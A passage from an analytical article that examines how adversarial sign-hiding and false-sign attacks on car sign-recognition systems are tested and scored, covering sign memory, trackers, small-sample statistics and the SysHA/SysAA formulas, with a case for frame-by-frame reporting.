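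A March news release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the results in more alarming terms. It said that attacks could make signs undetectable to some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others, leading to speeding or unintended emergency braking. But the test on the four cars covered only hiding attacks and recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. The release also cited the number of rides that Waymo's driverless taxis provide each week, although the researchers had tested cars sold to consumers.

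### Reading the result from the dashboard

Wang and colleagues counted the attack in each run as successful if the car's dashboard did not display the correct sign.

When a car displays a sign depends on the type of sign. A driver has to respond to a stop sign before reaching it, so a warning is useful during the approach. A speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the cars displayed it only after passing the sign. An observer who saw nothing on the dashboard 20 m before a speed limit sign could easily conclude that the attack had worked, even though the car had already read the sign and would display the limit after passing it.

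The delay also means the car has to store its reading of the sign. In the road tests described earlier, the sign left the picture 4 to 7 m before the camera reached it. At 5 mph, a car takes two to three seconds to cover that distance. A car that displays the limit after passing the sign must have stored it for at least that long, unless its camera has a much wider view.

A dashboard shows the result of the car's whole recognition process, including any tracker or voting rule, which is a big advantage over counting frames. But a yes-or-no score doesn't record how far away the car was when it registered the sign. This distance matters little at 5 mph, because a car braking gently at 3.4 m/s² stops in about 0.7 m, but at 30 mph it needs 26 m. If an altered stop sign appeared on the dashboard when the car was 10 m away, the attack would count as a failure, even though a car going 30 mph couldn't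 stop in that distance with hard braking.

At a normal speed, the car might therefore have missed the altered sign for the whole approach in some of the 84 runs in which the attack failed. To find out, researchers would have to compare the distances at which each car displayed the altered stop sign and a clean one. This wouldn't work for speed limit signs, because the car displays them too late for researchers to tell when it read them.

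The display also doesn't indicate what the car would do. A car might show the driver a stop sign without being designed to brake for it. Hiding the sign from such a car removes a reminder but leaves the driver in control.

### Three runs at 5 mph

Three runs are very few for estimating how often an attack works. The table gives the chance of each result for attacks with different true success rates, assuming the runs are independent.

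| True success rate | Three failures | Mixed results | Three successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

Three runs on their own can't show that a pattern is harmless or that it works every time. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail in all three runs about a third of the time, and a car that misses a stop sign on 30% of approaches is unsafe. A pattern with a 70% success rate would succeed in all three runs about as often.

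None of the 30 combinations gave mixed results. An attack with a 50% success rate would give mixed results three times out of four, so if even five of the combinations had been like that, the chance of seeing no mixed results among those five would be about 1 in 1,000. Most of the patterns must therefore have worked either almost always or almost never under the test conditions, which fits what Morgulis and colleagues saw from lap to lap.

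If the 28 unsuccessful combinations had worked in more than about 3.5% of runs on average, there would have been less than a 5% chance of all 84 runs failing.

Both calculations apply only to conditions like those in the test. Repeating a drive three times at the same place and speed shows the result is repeatable there, but gives little information about rain, dusk or another road. Chen and colleagues' untargeted sign, for instance, failed in some indoor photographs but worked throughout an outdoor drive. A pattern that failed three times on one car might work on the same car in different light.

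Low speed probably made the hiding attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car had six times as many frames in which to recognise the sign.

The two successful combinations are stronger evidence than the small number of runs suggests, because the car had many seconds to detect the sign on every run and never displayed it. It would have less time at 30 mph, so the attack would probably still work, unless motion blur weakened the pattern or the car's software behaved differently at higher speeds. The 28 failures are harder to extend to normal driving, because some of those patterns might hide a sign for 4 seconds but not for 22.

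### A stop sign shown for one second

The attacks' success rates on the cars were much lower than published rates. While looking for the reason, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory long after it is out of view.

The researchers showed a sign to a car for one to three seconds, then hid it for 20 to 60 seconds. In the version in their slides, they showed a stop sign for one second and hid it for a minute. When they then drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars still registered it.

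Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. They say the car stores the sign's type and location until it has finished responding to the sign. Even with the longest setting mentioned earlier, a tracker would have lost the hidden sign 2 seconds into the one-minute wait. A car with sign memory presumably uses its own movement to work out when it has reached the stored location.

Sign memory is useful when a lorry blocks the view of a sign, when low sun blinds the camera, and when a roadside sign leaves the picture before the car reaches it. Its designers may not have had adversarial signs in mind, but it makes hiding attacks much harder. A pattern that hides a stop sign within 25 m doesn't help the attacker if the car already detected and stored the sign at 40 m.

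Memory has the opposite effect on an appearing attack, because a false sign that the car detects briefly can stay in memory after the detector no longer registers it. Wang and colleagues built formulas based on this difference and used them to rescore earlier attacks.

The experiment shows that one second is long enough for a car to store a sign in memory, but not whether a single frame is enough. This affects how much protection memory provides at higher speeds. If a car needs a full second, it has to detect the sign steadily over 2.2 m of road at 5 mph and over 13.4 m at 30 mph. At 30 mph, an altered sign that the detector recognises only between 40 and 30 m away would never be stored. If the car can store a sign after two or three frames, the same 10 m would be more than enough.

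### The car without memory

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory "might be" a major factor in why the attacks failed. Their caution is justified, because the attacks also failed on the car without sign memory. Something else must have protected that car, and it may have protected the others too.

The most obvious possible explanation is poor transfer between models. The researchers computed their patterns for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and nobody outside the car companies knows how closely the cars' detectors resemble either one. Many patterns in earlier transfer tests had little effect on models other than the ones they were computed for. If that also happened here, the cars would have recognised the signs with or without memory.

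The scoring rule may also have contributed. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign, even briefly, which a car without memory can do. If such a car detected a stop sign only between 20 and 15 m away, at 5 mph it would display the sign for more than two seconds. An observer would record a failed attack, although the car might no longer detect the sign by the time it reached the junction. Under this rule, a hiding attack has to work for nearly the whole approach, whether or not the car has memory.

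Starting some runs much closer to the sign could help distinguish these explanations. If a pattern failed from 50 m but worked from 15 m, the car must have been relying on detections from early in the approach. If it failed from both distances, the pattern probably had little effect on the detector. Either result would help carmakers, because sign memory protects a car only if its detector can recognise the altered sign at some point.

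The three attacks were also older designs. In the 2023 simulations, RP2 and FTE caused many more missed stops when they were recomputed for realistic image sizes and the distances that matter for braking. The same changes might make the attacks more effective against a production car. But a car with sign memory can store a sign detected at any distance, so an attack would have to work across the whole detection range, which is harder.

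### False signs on production cars

Appearing attacks have done much better on production cars, though in separate tests. In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* introduced DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for road signs. The pictures can show ordinary subjects such as pandas, so that they look like street art or advertising. The team made the pictures to fool YOLO v5, then tested them on the sign-recognition systems of two production cars.

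One of the cars couldn't recognise stop signs, so the team mainly tested a picture meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit. On another car they used a picture meant to pass for a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures directly in front of the car and off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. A researcher in the back seat watched the dashboard and central screen, and the attack counted as a success if the false sign appeared on either.

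The team reports an overall success rate of 97%. With ten passes per scenario, that would be about one failure in 30 passes.

Because of sign memory, a car that stored the false sign on one pass could still have it on the next, so a single detection could produce several successes. The team therefore moved the car away from the site after each pass and made sure its memory was clear before starting again, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. Each of the ten passes was thus a separate test of whether the car detects the picture, although all took place on the same afternoon at the same location.

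The difference between the 97% and the 7% from the four-car study may not be due to memory, because the two studies used different methods and signs, and the DiffSign pictures were effective even without memory. In the team's own videos, YOLO v5 detected the false speed limit in 97% to 99% of frames, depending on the light, and Faster R-CNN in 84%. A picture that works in most frames on two very different detectors has a good chance of working on a third, whether or not the car has a memory for signs.

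Memory would matter more for the false stop sign at night, which the detector found in only 48% of frames. The DiffSign paper argues that a car with sign memory could turn this into a 100% success rate, since the car needs to detect the sign only once. The prediction is reasonable, but the tests on production cars took place in daylight and didn't include a false stop sign.

The pictures also look somewhat like road signs to people. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% said that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the type it imitated, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. The car's mistake may therefore come partly from the tolerance it needs to recognise signs that are faded, dirty or partly hidden. Driving the cars past similar artwork that the team hadn't optimised would show how often they report false signs anyway, but the paper describes no such control for its road test.

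Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, attacked production cars at night with patches of retroreflective material, which reflects light back towards its source. The patches are hard to notice in daylight and take effect only when the car's headlights light them up. The team tested two production systems, including the one in a 2024 Toyota Yaris. The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in moving tests from 35 m away, but only 60% of the time on a commercial system during driving. The lower rate on a real car again suggests that results from research models don't carry over directly to production cars, but misreading a sign on 60% of night-time passes is still a serious problem.

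None of these tests measured whether a production car stopped at a junction. Two experiments from 2026 measured stopping, but Tsai and colleagues used a small laboratory car, and *AdROD* used a simulated one. The simulated car began to brake after it had detected the stop sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. The researchers could then distinguish between a safe stop, a "marginal" stop, in which the car halted on the line or slightly beyond it, and a missed stop. On a production car, they would have to find the braking rule by experiment, driving the car towards the sign at normal speed and leaving enough empty road beyond the line to be safe if it didn't stop.

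## Scoring the same drives by frame and by approach

Testing a production car's sign-recognition system gives one result per drive, while most of the earlier drive-by tests reported a share of frames. Scoring the same drive with several rules for combining frames shows how much the result can depend on the rule.

### Five rules

- The average over frames is the share of all frames in which the detector misses the sign.
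- A rolling majority vote registers the sign when the detector has found it in at least three of the latest five frames.
- A consecutive-frame window scores the attack on its best unbroken stretch of the drive, here 50 frames long.
- A tracker starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, as in Baidu Apollo's settings.
- Memory after one detection stores the sign the first time the detector finds it and keeps it until the car has passed.

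Researchers calculate the average and the window score after the drive. The other three are rules that a car could follow on the road.

The window score can differ a lot from the average. Zhao and colleagues report that most of their stickers fooled YOLO v3 in over 50% of all outdoor frames but in over 93% of the best 100-frame window. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks models that turn camera images and text into driving decisions, uses a stricter version. It subtracts the error that occurs without an attack, then counts a success if the remaining error averages high enough over some unbroken stretch. The paper uses a window because small early errors can build up into a failure that an average over the whole drive understates, while a single bad moment may just be noise.

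### Twenty detections in 100 frames

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Its camera takes 20 frames a second and, for simplicity, keeps the sign in view until the car passes it. The car moves 67 cm between frames, so 100 frames cover an approach of 67 m. The detector finds the sign in 20 frames and misses it in 80. As calculated earlier, the car has to start braking 15 m from the sign if it brakes hard, or 26 m if it brakes gently.

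The table shows what each rule gives when the 20 detections come first, last, or in every fifth frame.

| Rule | First 20 frames | Last 20 frames | Every fifth frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average missed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Missed in best 50-frame window | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Majority vote | registers at 66 m, loses at 52 m | registers at 12 m, too late | never registers |
| Tracker | registers at 65 m, loses at 50 m | registers at 11 m, too late | never registers |
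| Memory after one detection | registers at 67 m and keeps | registers at 13 m, too late | registers at 64 m and keeps |

The average is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between a car that detects the sign at the start of the approach and one that detects it too late. The window score can't either, because both cases contain a long unbroken stretch of misses. It would need to account for where in the approach that stretch occurs.

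When the detections come before the misses, the result depends on how long the system keeps the sign in memory. The majority vote and the tracker both register the sign more than 60 m away, then lose it long before the car has to brake. Allowing the tracker more misses doesn't help much. With a limit of 40, the longest setting in the 2023 simulations, it deletes the track at about 27 m, just before even gentle braking would begin.

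When the detections come at the end of the approach, all three of the car's rules fail at 30 mph, and memory makes no difference because the car has no earlier detections to remember. A car doing 25 mph needs only about 10 m to stop, so with the same sign and the same detection distances it would register the sign in time under any of the three rules, although the average would still be 80%.

The rules' results differ most when detections are scattered. No five consecutive frames contain more than one detection, which is too few for the vote or for the tracker, which needs four in a row. A car that stores a sign after one detection registers it almost immediately, but a car that needed a quarter of a second of continuous detection, or five frames here, would never register it.

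Rearranging the detections can also reverse the tracker's result without changing the average. Suppose four detections fall in the first four frames and the other 16 fall in every sixth frame from the tenth onwards. The track starts at 65 m, and each gap of five misses is one miss too short to delete it, so the car is still tracking the sign when it needs to brake.

The success rate an attack needs to make a tracker lose an object also depends on how the misses are spaced. For a tracker that deletes an object after 60 misses in a row, Jia and colleagues get their figure of over 98% from 59/60, which assumes evenly spaced detections. If the misses are consecutive, 60 of them can delete a track in a much longer video with a far lower average success rate. In the example with the early detections, the tracker that waits for 40 misses loses the sign although the average is only 80%.

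Safety engineers can describe misses in a way that keeps this information. *The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a car's perception is safe, groups drives by "misperception patterns", such as missed objects within 20 m of the car, and treats distant misses as possibly harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to an example in which the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. For a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, the equivalent pattern would be any sequence of misses that leaves the sign unregistered when the car is 15 m away.

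### ShapeShifter's person drive

The same rules can be applied to a real drive with a much higher miss rate. Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in one of 405 frames in the video of the sign that Chen and colleagues altered to make the detector classify it as a person.

The detector missed the sign in 99.8% of frames on average. In the attack's best 100-frame window, it missed the sign in every frame. Such a window exists wherever the single detection fell, because at least 202 frames lie on one side of it. A majority vote would never have registered the sign, and neither would a tracker that needs two or more detections in a row. The car would have registered the sign only if a single detection were enough for it to remember the sign.

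Whether it does so in time depends on which frame it was, which the paper doesn't report. At the drive's average speed of about 8 mph, a car can stop in roughly one metre with hard braking, so a detection almost anywhere on the approach would have been early enough. At 30 mph, the detection would have had to come in the first 46 m of the 61 m approach. Indoors, the person pattern failed only from 5 feet away and 60 degrees to the side. This suggests the failure on the drive may also have come near the end, but one photograph is weak evidence.

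A faster car might not have recorded that frame. At 30 mph and 24 frames a second, the camera takes about 109 frames over 61 m instead of 405. If only one view produced the detection, the faster car would have had about a one in four chance of capturing it.

The paper doesn't give the confidence of that detection either. The group counted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%, so at the software's default threshold of 50%, the stop sign might have gone undetected in all 405 frames. Relying on a car to store a sign after a single weak detection would be rash, and a car that did so would also store many signs that don't exist.

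### Formulas for a car with sign memory

After finding that some production cars remember signs, Wang and colleagues proposed two formulas to replace the average over frames. They divide the approach into segments. With *p*ᵢ as the success rate of a hiding attack in segment *i*, and *n* as the number of segments, the score for the whole approach is

SysHA = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The attack has to hide the sign in every segment, because a car with memory needs to detect it in only one. For an appearing attack with success rate *q*ᵢ in segment *i*, the score is

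SysAA = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Each bracketed term is the chance that the false sign goes undetected in that segment. Multiplying the terms gives the chance that it goes undetected in every segment, and subtracting the product from one gives the chance that the car detects it at least once.

Each segment is *vτ* long, where *v* is the car's speed and *τ* is the memory threshold, which is how long the car must detect a sign before storing it. The number of segments is the length of the approach divided by *vτ*, rounded up.

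If both attacks work half the time in each of five segments, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 96.9%. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues used the first formula to rescore three published hiding attacks:

| Attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (Eykholt's group) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (Zhao's group) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

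RP2 and FTE lose almost nine tenths of their scores, and SIB loses about half. Because the score is a product, a poor result at any distance lowers the whole score, and an attack scores well only if it works at nearly every distance. The score is therefore sensitive to the measurements used. In the films that Wang and colleagues made for their 2023 simulations, YOLO v3 detected the sign with Zhao's pattern in every frame from 5 to 15 m. One segment entirely within that range would reduce SysHA to zero, so the 87.1% and 45.1% must come from other measurements.

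### RP2 at 30 mph

The 2023 films do give the RP2 figure. From the nearest band to the farthest, YOLO v2 missed the altered sign at these rates:

| Distance | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

The plain average is 56.8% for the altered sign and 49.6% for the clean sign, so most of RP2's score was not due to the attack.

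With a memory threshold of 0.25 seconds, a car at 30 mph covers 3.35 m per segment, so the 26 m between 30 m and 4 m contain just under eight segments. Some segments overlap two bands. If these get the lower of the two bands' success rates, the rates for the first five segments, counting outwards from 4 m, are 10%, 10%, 24%, 24% and 65%, and the attack nearly always works in the rest. Multiplying the rates gives about a 0.04% chance that the attack works in every segment. Using a length-weighted average for the overlapping segments raises this to about 0.2%. Either way, the car would almost certainly register the sign at some point.

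The published 6.6% is much higher because it is an average over three speeds and 20 memory thresholds. A longer threshold or a higher speed makes the segments longer, which leaves fewer rates to multiply. With a threshold of one second at 30 mph, for example, there would be only two segments, with average rates of about 27% and 93%, and SysHA would be about 25%. Results like that raise the average, while short thresholds add almost nothing to it. A real car's score could therefore be far above or below 6.6%, depending on its threshold.

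SysHA also doesn't account for the braking point. The two rates of 10% come from within about 11 m of the sign. A car at 30 mph can't stop in that distance, but detecting the sign there still lowers the attack's score. Excluding everything closer than 15 m and using the weighted averages raises RP2's score from about 0.2% to 54%.

Scoring the clean sign in the same way gives 58%. YOLO v2 is poor at finding stop signs early enough for a car at this speed, with or without the pattern. The formula suits a speed limit sign better, since a car can still use a reading made just before it passes the sign.

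### When misses come together

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the segments are independent, meaning that a miss in one segment doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The earlier simulations relied on the same assumption about single frames, and it is just as doubtful here.

Correlation between segments raises SysHA and lowers SysAA. If the attack with a 50% success rate in each of five segments either works in every segment of a drive or fails in every segment, SysHA rises from 3.1% to 50% and SysAA falls from 96.9% to 50%.

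Suppose, as a less extreme case, that the attack works in each segment with a probability of 80% on sunny days and 20% on cloudy days, and that half the days are sunny. The average is still 50%, but SysHA is now 16.4%, about five times the formula's value, and SysAA is 83.6%. Nearly all of the hiding attack's successes come on sunny days.

Correlation can raise the score only so far, because an attack can't hide a sign throughout the approach more often than it hides it in the weakest segment. For RP2 in the 30 mph example, correlation could raise the score from a fraction of a percent to at most 10%, if the segment rates are right. SIB's average was much higher, so correlation may be able to raise its score further.

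The production-car tests suggest that correlation can be strong, since the result for a given sign and car hardly changed from one drive to the next. Those tests compare whole drives rather than segments of one drive, but their results are hard to reconcile with an independent random outcome every few metres.

Tracker designers face the same problem. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that a detector's errors tend to persist because they depend on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. They added a hidden yes-or-no state to each tracked object to represent whether the detector can currently find it.

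In one of their examples, a tracker gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and then the detector misses the car three times in a row. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a 5% probability, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that its estimate drops to 11%. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, the estimate drops only to 87.5%. The car was still there, and the detector found it again in the next frame. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested, though they tracked vehicles, mostly with lidar, rather than signs.

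### From a frame average to a segment

The formulas also use the share of a segment's frames in which the attack works as the chance that it succeeds in that segment. Suppose a segment has five frames and the detector misses the sign in each with an independent probability of 50%, so the frame average is 50%. If the car stores a sign after one detection, the attack has to work in all five frames, which happens 3.1% of the time. If the car needs five detections in a row, one miss is enough, and the attack succeeds 96.9% of the time.

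The 50% would be right under both rules if the five frames always gave the same result. So the formulas make most sense if neighbouring frames are perfectly correlated within a segment and the correlation disappears at the segment boundary, which doesn't happen on any real road.

The ShapeShifter drive shows the effect on real data. At 24 frames a second, a threshold of 0.25 seconds corresponds to six frames. The segment with the only stop-sign detection has a success rate of five in six, and every other segment has a rate of 100%, so SysHA is 83%. This figure is a probability, although the outcome for this drive can be read directly from the video. A car that needed six detections in a row would certainly not have stored the sign, and a car that needed only one certainly would have.

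Success in one segment may not be enough for an appearing attack to make a car stop. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian showed a driving model a picture meant to pass for a stop sign. The model repeatedly reported the false sign, and on average it reported more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car never stopped for a stop sign in the trials.

This also qualifies the prediction that DiffSign's false stop sign, detected in 48% of frames at night, would fool a car with sign memory every time. If the rate were 48% in each of nine independent segments, SysAA would be 99.7%. But *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that the night-time pattern was weakest at larger distances. So a car might well detect the false sign once, but only when it is too close to stop.

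### What a frame-by-frame record would add

All of these calculations are attempts to recover information that the researchers had when they processed the video. A simple published record could list the time, distance to the sign, label and confidence for every frame. Readers could then apply a vote, a tracker or a memory threshold without assuming that frames are independent, check whether the car would have registered the sign before it had to brake, and see how the result changes with the confidence threshold.

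In the tests with their laboratory car, Tsai and colleagues logged nearly all of this: whether the detector found the sign in each frame, its confidence, the estimated distance, the time and the brake command. The brake command is useful because it shows when the car responded, which the detections alone can't show.

Recent work still often reports only the share of frames in which an attack works. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested patches on driving models that process both images and text. The patches worked in 65% to 79% of frames on models other than the ones they were made for, which the paper describes as "sustained attack effectiveness". It reports this measure instead of a single success or failure per drive to show how persistent the attacks were. But a rate of 79% could come from one long stretch of success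 or from an attack that fails about every fifth frame, and a tracker would respond very differently to the two.

The record should also include a clean sign and several separate approaches. From a complete list of 405 frames from one drive, a reader can work out exactly what a given tracker would have done on that drive, but not whether the same sign would have produced the same list an hour later.
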